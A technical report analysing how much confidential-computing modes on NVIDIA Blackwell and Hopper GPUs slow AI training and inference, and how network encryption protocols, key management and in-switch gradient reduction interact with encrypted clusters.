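The unexplained slowdown probably comes from a fixed delay on every message. For small writes from one B200 to another, Asad and Grunseid measured a median delay of 3.7 microseconds normally and 14.5 in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, who work at another confidential-AI company, Tinfoil, found a similar delay on eight B300s, where each exchange of up to a megabyte took 10 to 15 microseconds longer.

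A Blackwell GPU can send nearly 10 megabytes over NVLink during the 11 microseconds of extra delay. For smaller messages, the delay is longer than the transfer.

In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, a ring of eight GPUs sums 537 megabytes of activations by sending pieces of 67 megabytes, each taking about 75 microseconds at full speed. The measured loss of bandwidth raises that to 88 microseconds, and the fixed delay raises it to 99. Communication then takes 33% longer instead of 18.6%, so the dense model would slow down by 13% if it spent only about 40% of its step communicating. The FP8 result becomes possible too. This is only an illustration, since NVIDIA's communication library splits and overlaps its messages in ways that hide some of the delay, and the message sizes in these runs aren't public.

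Verma and Drean also ran their tests on eight H200s, Hopper GPUs that don't encrypt NVLink traffic. The extra delay was 9 to 13 microseconds, almost the same as on Blackwell, so most of it can't come from encrypting the link. Verma and Drean think the GPU's firmware does some bookkeeping each time it starts a transfer in confidential mode, but the firmware is closed-source and they couldn't confirm it. Large transfers kept 94% of their normal bandwidth on Hopper and 89% on Blackwell.

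Their training results support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned existing models, which means training them a little further on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The table below converts their reported throughput losses to time per step.

| Study | Hardware | Training run | Step time, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
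| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default buckets | 41.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, large buckets | 3.03 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B dense, bf16 | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B dense, FP8 | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts | 1.11 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22 |
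| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 31B, LoRA | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 70B, LoRA | 1.42 |

The Hopper servers slowed down by 22% in full fine-tuning even though the links between their GPUs were not encrypted. Part of the slowdown in confidential training therefore comes from confidential mode itself, and would remain even if encrypting the links added no overhead.

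Both groups used the same version of NVIDIA's driver, so it doesn't explain Verma and Drean's larger slowdowns. Verma and Drean used different training software, ran each test only once per mode, and fine-tuned with a ready-made recipe, which is probably less efficient per step than a company's own tuned training code. Both companies sell confidential computing and presumably want small slowdowns, which makes the larger figures somewhat more believable. Asad and Grunseid's runs are the better guide to what careful engineering can achieve on one server.

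### The cost of each command

A GPU waits for the CPU to send it commands, such as "multiply these two matrices". Confidential mode encrypts these commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that this increased the time to send one to a single B200 from about 3.5 microseconds to 15.7. On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, it took about 31 microseconds. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured an increase from 7.4 microseconds to 26, and traced most of it to the setup before encryption rather than the encryption itself.

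A training step can involve thousands of commands. If each took an extra 27 microseconds, 5,000 of them would add 0.14 seconds, more than half of the 0.24 seconds that the mixture-of-experts run lost per step. This is an upper limit because the CPU normally queues commands while the GPU works through earlier ones, so the GPU is idle only if the queue empties.

The queue empties more easily when each command involves little work, which is how Verma and Drean explain their LoRA results. LoRA needs nearly as many commands and transfers per step as full fine-tuning but does less arithmetic, so the same fixed overhead takes up more of the step.

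Software can avoid much of this by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command, a feature NVIDIA calls CUDA graphs. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates a language model generating text, with about 181 commands per step. In confidential mode, the program took 2.41 times as long as normal when the CPU sent every command separately, and 1.04 times as long when the CPU replayed a recording. A real training step is longer than this imitation of inference and harder to record in one piece.

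### Which way of splitting the model costs most

Tensor parallelism is the most sensitive to slower communication, because no GPU can start on the next layer until the sum for the previous one has finished, which leaves little computation to overlap with the communication. Data parallelism sums gradients that aren't needed until the end of the step, so much of that communication can overlap with the backward pass. Pipeline parallelism needs no large sums.

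Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts training run used expert parallelism and slowed down by 11%, nearly as much as the dense model. Yet they class expert parallelism with the methods that add almost no overhead, on the grounds that it creates little synchronous traffic. A likely reason for the slowdown, which they give elsewhere in the same work, is that sending tokens to experts involves many small writes, and small writes take four times as long with encryption.

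Their cleanest evidence on parallelism comes from inference. They served two large models and varied the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Slowdown with tensor parallelism | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The model with tensor parallelism lost more throughput as prompts got longer, because a longer prompt means more activations to sum across GPUs. The other model lost less as prompts got longer, because the fixed overhead became a smaller part of the total computation. The two models were different and ran on different numbers of GPUs, so the trends are more informative than the individual percentages.

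Using fewer GPUs per model also reduced the overhead of confidential mode. In a separate test of the model from the tensor-parallel column, Asad and Grunseid split it over four GPUs instead of eight. The overhead fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. Verma and Drean found a similar pattern with the Kimi K2.6 model, which kept 73% of its normal throughput under heavy load when split four ways and 68% when split eight ways.

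Asad and Grunseid's low figures for inference depend on a change to the software. With unmodified software, a small model on a single GPU lost 35 to 39% of its throughput because the program that schedules requests had to wait for each batch of new tokens to come back from the GPU. After they moved that wait to a separate thread, a single-GPU server lost less than 1%.

Even with well-configured inference, confidential mode on eight GPUs added 14.4% overhead when answers were 256 tokens long, compared with 1.1% when they were 2,048. A language model processes its prompt all at once, using large all-reduces, then generates its answer one token at a time, using small ones. Confidential mode slows prompt processing more, so longer answers lower the average overhead. A training step resembles prompt processing with a backward pass added, and no phase of small all-reduces follows it. This is probably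 why the overhead is at least 11% for training but 3% for inference on the same hardware.

A large layer may not fit on one GPU, so a developer may still need tensor parallelism, but can split each layer over as few GPUs as memory allows.

### Number formats

Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 for confidential training. They reason that FP8 speeds up the arithmetic but does not reduce the traffic between GPUs, so the traffic takes up a larger share of a shorter step.

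The paper's own measurements don't fit this argument, although it is sound in general and agrees with the formula, since a shorter computation raises *f*. Without confidential mode, the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds and the bf16 step 13.95, so FP8 made the step longer. And if the traffic were the same in both formats, encrypting it should add the same number of seconds, but confidential mode added 1.85 seconds to the bf16 step and 3.5 to the FP8 step.

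One possible cause is the scaling that FP8 requires. One byte can represent only a narrow range of values, so the software multiplies numbers by a scaling factor to make them fit. The "delayed" version used in the experiments chooses this factor from the largest values in recent steps, and GPUs that share a layer normally have to agree on it. This adds small messages and commands, which confidential mode slows down most. Nobody has tested this explanation, and other ways of scaling FP8 might perform better.

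Developers use one-byte formats to make training cheaper, so it is worth checking whether the 24% figure holds up. If it does, a developer who switched from FP8 to bf16 to avoid it would lose whatever FP8 normally saves on its model.

### The path between CPU and GPU

The encrypted path from CPU to GPU is far slower than NVLink, but this hardly matters for training on text. Asad and Grunseid's figure of about 10 gigabytes per second applies to large transfers. Small transfers are much slower because each has a fixed overhead, and 4-kilobyte transfers reached only 0.13 gigabytes per second.

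The slowdown also depends on the kind of memory. Programmers usually speed up transfers by pinning memory, or locking it in place so that the GPU can fetch it directly. On a B300, Verma and Drean got 55.7 gigabytes per second from pinned memory in normal mode and between 4 and 11 in confidential mode. Ordinary memory only dropped from 19.2 to 15.0, so pinning memory slows transfers under confidential computing.

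A batch of 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens takes up about 131 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token. Moving it takes well under a millisecond, while a training step lasts seconds. Loading a 41-billion-weight model in bf16 means moving 82 gigabytes, which takes about a second if eight GPUs each load an eighth of it. Images take up more space. In Lee's emulation, encrypting a batch of 1,024 images on the CPU took 8.6% of a ResNet-50 step on two GPUs, but the emulation's CPU code was several times slower than the path on Blackwell.

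GPUs draw slightly less power in confidential mode because they spend more time waiting. The mode also reserves about 700 megabytes of each B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory, regardless of model size.

### Racks of 72 and clusters of 100,000

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much confidential mode slows NVIDIA's 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. If the fixed delay per message were still about 11 microseconds, a ring of 72 GPUs would incur it 142 times per all-reduce, adding about 1.5 milliseconds. At Rubin's NVLink speed, sending the data for the 537-megabyte sum would take only 0.6 milliseconds, so the delay would add far more time than the lost bandwidth. Developers could avoid most of the delay by splitting each layer over eight GPUs instead of 72, or by using a tree, in which GPUs combine their values in pairs and the number of rounds grows slowly. However, the GPUs in the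 middle of a tree do more encryption than the rest, and in Lee's emulation trees took 1.81 times as long as rings.

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 GPUs and training takes 13% longer, as it did for Asad and Grunseid's dense model. The cluster does the work of about 88,000 unprotected GPUs, and a 90-day run takes 102 days. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 12 days cost about $86 million. The developer could instead finish on time with 13,000 more GPUs. At the 960 watts that each GPU drew in normal training, the added chips alone would need about 13 megawatts. With the 24% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for FP8, the run would take 112 days.

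These estimates assume that a cluster loses the same fraction as a single server. A real run could lose less, because its engineers would have good reason to tune it and might split the model in ways that need less traffic between GPUs. It could also lose more, because part of the communication in a large run goes between servers. The formula needs a separate term, with its own *f* and *r*, for each network that the data crosses. The *r* for traffic between servers could be much larger than anything measured on NVLink, because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA and sends that traffic through the 10-gigabyte-per-second path instead.

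## Can the network between servers be encrypted at full speed?

The newest network cards carry 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, and a large cluster usually has at least one card for every GPU. Cards with built-in encryption circuits can probably encrypt traffic that fast. Confidential servers still can't send data at that speed, because the data reaches the card through the much slower path from GPU to CPU.

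Training traffic between servers normally uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. RDMA runs over Ethernet or over InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers. On Ethernet, a developer can choose among several encryption protocols, which differ mainly in who holds the keys.

### What each protocol encrypts

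MACsec encrypts traffic on each cable separately. The devices at each end share a key, so a switch decrypts every packet and encrypts it again for the next cable. In a cluster with three layers of switches, a packet can cross five switches and is plaintext inside each one. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, written by the encryption vendor Rambus, MACsec therefore requires trust in every device along the route. It protects well against cable tapping, which makes it useful on long links between data centres, but it does little against an operator that runs the switches.

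IPsec encrypts packets at the sender and decrypts them at the receiver, so switches can read the addresses but not the contents. IPsec works for RDMA over Ethernet because the common version, RoCEv2, carries its traffic in ordinary IP packets. However, IPsec normally needs separate keys and counters for every pair of endpoints.

Google designed PSP for its own data centres. It also encrypts end to end, with a key for each connection, but needs much less memory on the network card. According to Google's *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, the company uses PSP within and between its data centres and keeps IPsec for links where it has to work with other companies' equipment.

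Ultra Ethernet is a newer standard from a consortium that includes AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. It replaces the RDMA protocol that Ethernet inherited from InfiniBand, and it has an optional security layer in which all the network cards in a training job can share one group key. In the specification's security model, the switches are untrusted, and only the part of each network card that does the encryption is trusted (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025).

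| Protocol | Encrypts between | Plaintext in switches? | Traffic that one leaked key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Neighbouring devices | Yes | One cable |
| IPsec | Two endpoints | No | One pair of endpoints |
| PSP | Two endpoints, per connection | No | One connection, or everything a card receives if its device key leaks |
| Ultra Ethernet | Members of a group | No | The whole group |

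### Keys for 100,000 cards

A cluster with 100,000 network cards has about 5 billion pairs of cards. If every pair had its own keys, each card would need keys for 99,999 others. At 32 bytes per key and one key for each direction, that is 6.4 megabytes, plus counters and records for detecting replays. A server's main memory could hold this, but it is a lot for the fast memory inside a network card, which has to find the right key for each packet within nanoseconds.

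Replacing all 5 billion keys daily would take about 58,000 key exchanges per second across the cluster, but each card would take part in only about one per second. Many pairs of cards also never communicate. In a ring all-reduce, for example, each GPU sends data to only one neighbour. Pairwise keys could therefore work for a run with a fixed layout, although engineers would have to set up new ones whenever they replaced a server or rearranged the job.

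PSP avoids storing most of the keys by computing them when needed. Each network card has a device key, which it generated itself and which software can't read. When server B sets up a connection to receive data from server A, B's card chooses an index number and computes a connection key from the device key and that index. B sends the index and the connection key to A through a channel that is already secure. A's card then encrypts each packet with the connection key and writes the index in the packet's unencrypted header. When the packet arrives, B's card uses the index to recompute the key and decrypts the packet.

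B's card never stores the connection key, so receiving over 100,000 connections takes no more key memory than receiving over one. A still has to store the keys it sends with, but it can keep them in main memory and give its card the right one with each packet.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, network cards usually replace their device key once a day and keep the previous one so existing connections still work. Software has to reconnect before the next replacement, so in a 90-day run it would rebuild every connection about 90 times. Linux supports PSP only for TCP, while most training traffic uses RDMA.

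PSP's design assumes that the server's owner is trustworthy. The Linux documentation warns that some cards may let the host request the key for any index, and in a confidential cluster the operator controls the host. The operator can also get the sending keys if the card fetches them from memory the operator can read. PSP can protect a developer from the operator only if the card is inside the TEE.

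### How Ultra Ethernet derives keys

Ultra Ethernet calls the cards that share a group key a secure domain. A management service gives the key to each member. In the mode designed for clusters, each card derives its own sending key:

sending key = KDF(group key, epoch, rekey number, sender's ID)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function that produces new keys from an old one. Ultra Ethernet builds it from AES.

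To send a packet to card 52, card 7 derives its sending key, encrypts the packet, and puts the secure domain's number, its own ID and a packet counter in the unencrypted header. Card 52 looks up the group key for that domain and derives card 7's sending key from it. The two cards don't need to exchange anything beforehand, and each stores one group key, or two while the group is changing keys.

In a simpler mode, every card encrypts directly with the group key. The standard requires cards to support this mode but only recommends that they support the one with derived keys. When 100,000 cards share a key, no two may ever use the same nonce, so each card has to include its ID in its nonces.

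A single shared key also reaches its packet limit sooner. In *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who helped write the standard, put that limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets per key, depending on assumptions about the attacker. A card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 800 gigabits per second sends 24 million per second, so it would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in 17 minutes. If 100,000 cards shared a key and the limit applied to their combined traffic, they would reach even the upper limit in about 10 milliseconds.

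In the mode with derived keys, the rekey number solves this problem. It comes from part of the packet counter, so the sender changes keys automatically as it sends packets, and the receiver can tell from the header which key to use. In the specification's example, the key changes every 2^32 packets, or about every three minutes at full speed. The 48-bit packet counter would last 133 days at that speed.

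A card that loses power may also lose its counter and start reusing nonces. Unless it saved the counter, it has to get a new epoch number from the management service before sending again. Hardware fails often in a cluster this size, so the management service has to stay available throughout the run. The standard doesn't specify how the service checks that a card is genuine or how it delivers the keys.

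The Ultra Ethernet Consortium is still revising details that affect whether different companies' cards can communicate. The *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) correct the pseudocode for building the 256-bit key because it did not match the reference implementation. The *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) clarify how to create the mask that hides the nonce when cards use the group key directly. Two cards that followed different versions of these steps couldn't decrypt each other's packets, but the mismatch wouldn't expose any data.

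### What an attacker can still do to the traffic

Ultra Ethernet's authentication tags show whether a packet was changed, but the transport protocol has to detect replayed packets. To stop packet numbers from repeating, each encrypted connection must close after about 2 billion packets. One connection running at full speed would reach that limit in 88 seconds.

One type of Ultra Ethernet transfer has no replay protection. It is for operations that are supposed to be harmless to repeat, such as writing the same data to the same address. But training software reuses its memory buffers, so an attacker who replayed an old write might replace new gradients with old ones. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium suggests adding a nonce in the application, changing keys to shorten the window for attack, or turning off this type of transfer.

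An attacker who can only inject bad packets may also be able to interrupt training, because a card must drop all traffic in a secure domain and alert the management service after too many packets fail authentication. The operator could interrupt training by unplugging a cable, so this matters mainly for attackers with less access.

### What one leaked group key exposes

Any member of a group can derive every other member's sending key. Authentication therefore proves that a packet came from someone in the group, but not which member sent it. An attacker who breaks into one server could read traffic between two others and forge packets from either of them.

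Sharing a group key weakens one of the advantages of splitting a model across many servers. Normally, someone who breaks into one server gets only that server's slice of the weights. But the operator can record encrypted traffic at switches throughout the cluster. With a group key from one server, the operator could decrypt all the group's traffic recorded since it began using that key. Those recordings may include weights and gradients from every slice.

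Changing the group key limits the damage only if the new key is independent of the old one. The standard allows the management service to send cards a new key or instructions for deriving one. If the cards derived it from the old key alone, an attacker with the old key could do the same. To remove a compromised card, the service has to change the key without sending that card the new key or the instructions for deriving it, or move the other cards to a new group.

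Smaller groups would also help. Suppose a developer arranges 100,000 cards in a grid with 100 rows of 1,000, and each card communicates only with others in its row or column. Each row and column could have its own group key. A card would hold two keys instead of one, and stealing both would expose traffic among about 1,100 cards, or 1% of the cluster. Smaller groups wouldn't stop an attacker who could break into many servers the same way, perhaps through a shared bug.

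IPsec may also move towards derived keys. In the draft internet standard *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (2026), Xia, Jiang and Yue propose this for a planned successor to IPsec's packet format. They warn that a stolen root key could affect everything derived from it. Their design also lets a switch or network card pass traffic between groups by decrypting it with one group's key and encrypting it with another's. This keeps the groups separate, but the device has access to the plaintext.

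### InfiniBand

Many training clusters use InfiniBand, whose partition keys and memory keys control access but don't encrypt data. A partition key is a 16-bit label on each packet, and a network card accepts only packets whose label matches one of its partitions. A memory key is a 32-bit number that a program creates when it makes part of its memory available to other machines, and any request to read or write that memory must include it.

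Both keys cross the network unencrypted, so someone tapping a cable can copy them and forge requests. InfiniBand packets also carry checksums, but computing a checksum requires no secret, so an attacker can change a packet and recompute it. The operator's management software assigns the partitions. These protections can separate an honest operator's customers from each other, but they don't protect a customer from the operator.

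IPsec and PSP encrypt internet packets, which native InfiniBand traffic doesn't use. NVIDIA's manual for the ConnectX-9, its newest network card for AI clusters, lists hardware support for IPsec and PSP but no encryption for native InfiniBand traffic. On an InfiniBand network, the developer would therefore have to encrypt data before it reaches the card, probably in software. The ConnectX-9 can also run Ethernet at 800 gigabits per second, so a developer who wants the card to encrypt RDMA traffic has a reason to choose Ethernet.

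### Can the card encrypt fast enough?

AES-GCM is easy to speed up in hardware because a chip can encrypt many 16-byte blocks at once. A circuit that starts one new block per clock cycle at 1 gigahertz encrypts 16 gigabytes per second, so seven such circuits could keep up with an 800-gigabit-per-second network card. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt NVLink traffic at up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, nine times the network card's speed.

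Vendors say their products can encrypt this traffic at full speed. NVIDIA's slides for the Hot Chips conference list "line rate network encryption" among the features of the ConnectX-8, the ConnectX-9's predecessor (Burstein, 2025, *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*). The slides also graph RDMA performance close to 800 gigabits per second, but don't indicate that encryption was on. Rambus sells designs for Ultra Ethernet encryption circuits that it rates at up to 1.6 terabits per second, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*. No independent measurement of either product encrypting RDMA traffic at full speed seems to be public.

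Ultra Ethernet adds a 16-byte tag and an 8-byte counter to each encrypted packet, together 0.6% of a 4-kilobyte packet, plus a few more bytes of header. The cipher is unlikely to be what slows down a confidential cluster.

### Getting data from the GPU to the card

Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA because the network card is outside the TEE and the GPU must not give it plaintext. On the Blackwell servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, a transfer from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another has to go through these steps instead:

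1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts it into the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
3. The CPU encrypts it again with a key for the network and puts it in another unprotected buffer.
4. The network card sends the ciphertext to the other server.
5. The other server's CPU decrypts it, then encrypts it for its own GPU.
6. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

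That makes six rounds of encryption or decryption, four of them on CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, but the 10-gigabyte-per-second path between CPU and GPU would limit an 800-gigabit network card to about a tenth of its speed. Another of their tests reached 3.5 gigabytes per second from CPU to GPU, versus 51.6 with confidential mode off.

An all-reduce makes each GPU send and receive at the same time. If both directions share the one CPU core that handles that GPU's encryption, each might get closer to 5 gigabytes per second.

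Using more cores for each GPU would not be enough. At 13.9 gigabytes per second per core, each round of encryption or decryption at 100 gigabytes per second takes about 7.2 cores. With eight GPUs sending and receiving at full speed, and two rounds on the CPU in each direction, a server would need about 230 cores for encryption alone, while Asad and Grunseid's server has 128.

The effect on training depends on how much data must leave each server. Suppose a developer trains many copies of Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-weight dense model, one per server, and adds up their gradients at every step. At two bytes per weight, each of a server's eight GPUs has about 10 gigabytes of gradients and sends nearly twice that in a ring all-reduce. The transfer takes about 0.2 seconds at 100 gigabytes per second and 2 seconds at 10.

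The model takes 14 seconds per step without confidential mode, so the slower network would add about 13% if none of the transfer overlapped with computation. The 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model would have about as much data to send, but its steps take only 2.2 seconds, so it would slow down by about 80% on the same assumptions. Both slowdowns would be a little more than twice as large at 5 gigabytes per second, and they would come on top of the slowdown from encrypting NVLink.

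### Sending less data between servers

Developers can reduce this overhead by keeping more traffic inside a server or rack. If eight GPUs in a server each have a full copy of the model, they can add up their gradients over NVLink and then send only the total to other servers, which cuts each GPU's network traffic to about an eighth. This doesn't help in the example above, because each of those GPUs has gradients for a different slice of the model.

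The developer could also let each copy of the model train for many steps before combining the results. Combining them every 100 steps instead of every step would cut average network traffic by 99%. However, the copies diverge between combinations, so the developer would have to check that the final model was as good.

Encrypting data on the GPU with a network key wouldn't by itself avoid the slow path. The CPU would no longer need to encrypt the data for the network, but NVIDIA's software would still encrypt it again to move it through the bounce buffer, at the same 10 gigabytes per second.

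### What TDISP would change

TDISP would let the GPU and the network card join the developer's TEE. On an Intel server, the confidential virtual machine would first use SPDM to check the card's identity and firmware, according to *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)*. TDISP would then lock the settings of the part of the card assigned to that virtual machine. If the host tried to change them afterwards, the card would stop working with the virtual machine's private data. Once the virtual machine accepted the card, Intel's TDX software would let the card access the virtual machine's private memory.

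With both devices inside the TEE, the card could read gradients from the GPU over an encrypted PCIe link, encrypt them for the network and send them. The CPU would set up the transfer but wouldn't have to handle the data. Both devices need TDISP for this, as the CPU cost at full speed shows:

| Devices inside the TEE | Work left for the CPU when sending | CPU cores for eight GPUs at 100 GB/s each way |
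|---|---|---|
| Neither | Decrypt from GPU, encrypt for network | 230 |
| GPU only | Encrypt for network | 115 |
| Network card only | Decrypt from GPU | 115 |
| Both | None | 0 |

Even 115 cores would take up most of the CPU capacity in Asad and Grunseid's server, leaving none to feed the GPUs if other software needed the rest. If the network card had TDISP but the GPU did not, the single-core limit on the GPU's path would remain.

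The support needed for this isn't clearly available as of late 2026. Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell system still lacked it in June, and NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 manual lists GPUDirect RDMA, secure boot and signed firmware updates, but not TDISP. Secure boot stops the card from running unauthorised firmware, but without attestation a remote developer can't confirm that secure boot worked.

NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin encrypts every bus in its 72-GPU rack, but that doesn't prove that the network cards are inside the TEE or that GPUDirect RDMA works in confidential mode. A developer planning a confidential cluster should ask NVIDIA to demonstrate both, with encryption on and data moving between servers.

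In NVIDIA's GB300 rack, which uses an updated version of Blackwell, the obstacle is that Blackwell's confidential mode can't be used with the rack's Grace CPUs. The physical connection isn't a problem, because the ConnectX-8 contains a PCIe switch that connects directly to the GPU, according to Burstein.

Ultra Ethernet doesn't solve this problem either, because its encryption starts at the network card. The standard leaves the path between the card and the rest of the server out of scope. Hoefler and colleagues say its designers intended it to work with mechanisms such as TDISP to provide complete protection.

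### Who controls the network card

A network card that does the encryption is part of the TCB, but cloud providers want to control the cards to manage the network and keep customers apart.

The Vera Rubin rack makes this conflict sharper. Each compute tray includes a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processors. Cloud providers run their management software on it, separately from the customer's software. NVIDIA says that in the BlueField Astra architecture, the DPU has dedicated connections to the ConnectX-9 cards and controls all network traffic entering or leaving the tray. The provider sets the network rules, and the ConnectX-9 hardware enforces them.

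This is useful for stopping one customer from reaching another's servers. But if the provider's software could also install encryption keys, turn off encryption or copy packets before the card encrypted them, the encryption wouldn't protect customers from the provider. TDISP could solve this by locking the settings that affect a customer's data while leaving the provider in charge of routing and bandwidth. For that to work, NVIDIA would have to make clear who controls what and include the relevant settings in the card's attestation report.

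WWT says that InfiniBand training traffic on Vera Rubin goes through the ConnectX-9 cards without passing through BlueField-4, even though BlueField-4 controls the cards. It says NVIDIA's monitoring software still collects metadata about this traffic on each server. Traffic patterns could therefore reveal something about a training run, as they can on NVLink.

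## Can switches add up gradients without seeing them?

A switch can add up gradients it can't read if the GPUs first mask them with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Researchers have built this in software, but no commercial confidential cluster seems to use it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell servers, confidential mode turns off addition in the switches, so the GPUs do the adding and send up to twice as much data.

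### How a switch adds

Switches normally just forward packets, but with in-network reduction they also add up the GPUs' values on the way. NVIDIA's version, SHARP, arranges the switches in a tree. Each GPU sends its gradient to the nearest switch, which adds up everything it receives and passes one subtotal to the switch above. The top switch adds the subtotals, and the total travels back down to every GPU. According to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of such systems, the switches add in their own arithmetic units at the full speed of the link.

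With a reducing switch, each GPU sends its gradient once, while in a ring all-reduce it sends nearly twice that much. If only GPUs add, then however they are arranged, merging *p* gradients into one takes at least *p* − 1 transfers of a whole gradient, and sending the total back to the other GPUs takes *p* − 1 more. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) uses the same minimum of 2(*p* − 1) gradients of traffic. For eight GPUs that is 14 gradients, compared with eight when a switch does the adding.

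### What this is worth in training

NVIDIA built the first version of SHARP for the small messages used in scientific computing. The second version added support for the large messages that AI needs. NVIDIA reports that this version doubled all-reduce bandwidth, which made training the language model BERT 17% faster. A run that is 17% faster takes about 14.5% less time. If that saving came entirely from halving the all-reduce time, the GPUs had been waiting for all-reduces for about 29% of each step.

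SHARP helps less when GPUs spend less time waiting for gradients. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a job on 16 GPUs in two servers. The job sent most of its gradients during the backward pass, and each GPU did 99% as much work as in a smaller run, so SHARP could have recovered at most 1%. This is an estimate, because SHARP wasn't available on that network. The same report argues that the gain grows with scale, because the delays of long rings become harder to overlap with computation. Many training clusters use SHARP, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), so their engineers presumably find it worthwhile.

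NVLink has its own version, in the NVSwitch chips of Hopper and later servers. *TokenWeave* (2025), a paper on faster inference, explains that this version depends on multicast addresses, each of which refers to a location in the memory of several GPUs. When a GPU writes to such an address, the switch copies the packet to all of them. When a GPU reads from it with a special instruction, the switch fetches the value from each of them and returns the sum.

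### Why encryption gets in the way

A switch can't sum gradients by adding their AES-GCM ciphertexts. Suppose one GPU encrypts 5 (0101 in binary) with the random-looking stream 0110 and sends 0011, which is 3. Another encrypts 2 (0010) with the stream 1100 and sends 1110, which is 14. A switch that adds 3 and 14 in four bits gets 1. Removing both streams gives 11, but the right answer is 7. The receiver would also reject the packet, because neither GPU's authentication tag matches the sum.

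Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast and, with it, NVLink SHARP. Asad and Grunseid hit this limit with a routine that combines an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it. They got it working by switching to a version without multicast, in which the GPUs access one another's memory directly and do the addition themselves.

Losing in-switch reduction could add more time than encryption does. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, eight GPUs sum 537 megabytes of activations. In a ring, each GPU sends 940 megabytes, which takes 1.04 milliseconds at full NVLink speed. A perfect reducing switch would take 0.60 milliseconds, so losing it adds 0.45 milliseconds, while the bandwidth lost to encryption adds only 0.19. A real switch would save less than a perfect one. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) finds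 that the way GPUs start these reductions wastes some of the link's bandwidth.

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark doesn't show how much speed confidential mode loses when switches can't add up gradients. Their all-reduce ran at only 185 gigabytes per second even in normal mode, far below what NVLink allows with or without a reducing switch. If their training software used the switches to add up gradients in normal mode, some of the 11 to 24% slowdown they attribute to encryption comes from losing that ability.

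It isn't clear whether Vera Rubin changes this. Its NVLink switches have the hardware for adding, since each tray of them can do 14.4 trillion one-byte operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. NVIDIA also lists multicast among the features of the older GB300 rack, but the Blackwell generation's confidential mode doesn't work in that rack. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said whether a Vera Rubin rack allows multicast in confidential mode. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) hints that it might, because the talk was about attesting the rack's GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. If the switches are trusted, NVIDIA could let them add plaintext, but it might attest them only to make sure that they route packets correctly.

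### Letting the switch decrypt

A developer who gives up in-network reduction doesn't have to trust any switch, but the cluster has to carry more traffic. The extra traffic adds more delay in a confidential cluster than in an ordinary one, because of the slow path between GPU and CPU. In the earlier example, the all-reduce between servers took about 2 seconds on that path, and a reducing switch would cut that to about 1 second.

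The most direct way to recover that second is to have the switch decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the total. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which presented an early system for adding gradients in switches, called this "likely costly" and suggested that developers might leave training traffic unencrypted instead.

Most of the cost is in chip hardware. A Vera Rubin switch tray carries 28.8 terabytes per second, so decrypting all incoming data and encrypting all outgoing data would take 1,800 circuits running at 16 gigabytes per second each. The rack's nine switch trays together would need as much encryption hardware as its 72 GPUs, because the switches would have to decrypt every byte the GPUs encrypt.

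*HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) raises two more objections. The first is that packets can take changing routes, so every switch might need the keys. This matters less for SHARP, whose management software sets up the trees, so the keys could go only to the switches in a tree. On a rented cluster, though, the operator runs that software, and the developer would have to check which switches it had picked. The second objection is that programs in a CPU's TEE slow down whenever the processor enters or leaves it. This is a weak objection for a switch with fixed adding circuits, which has no such transitions.

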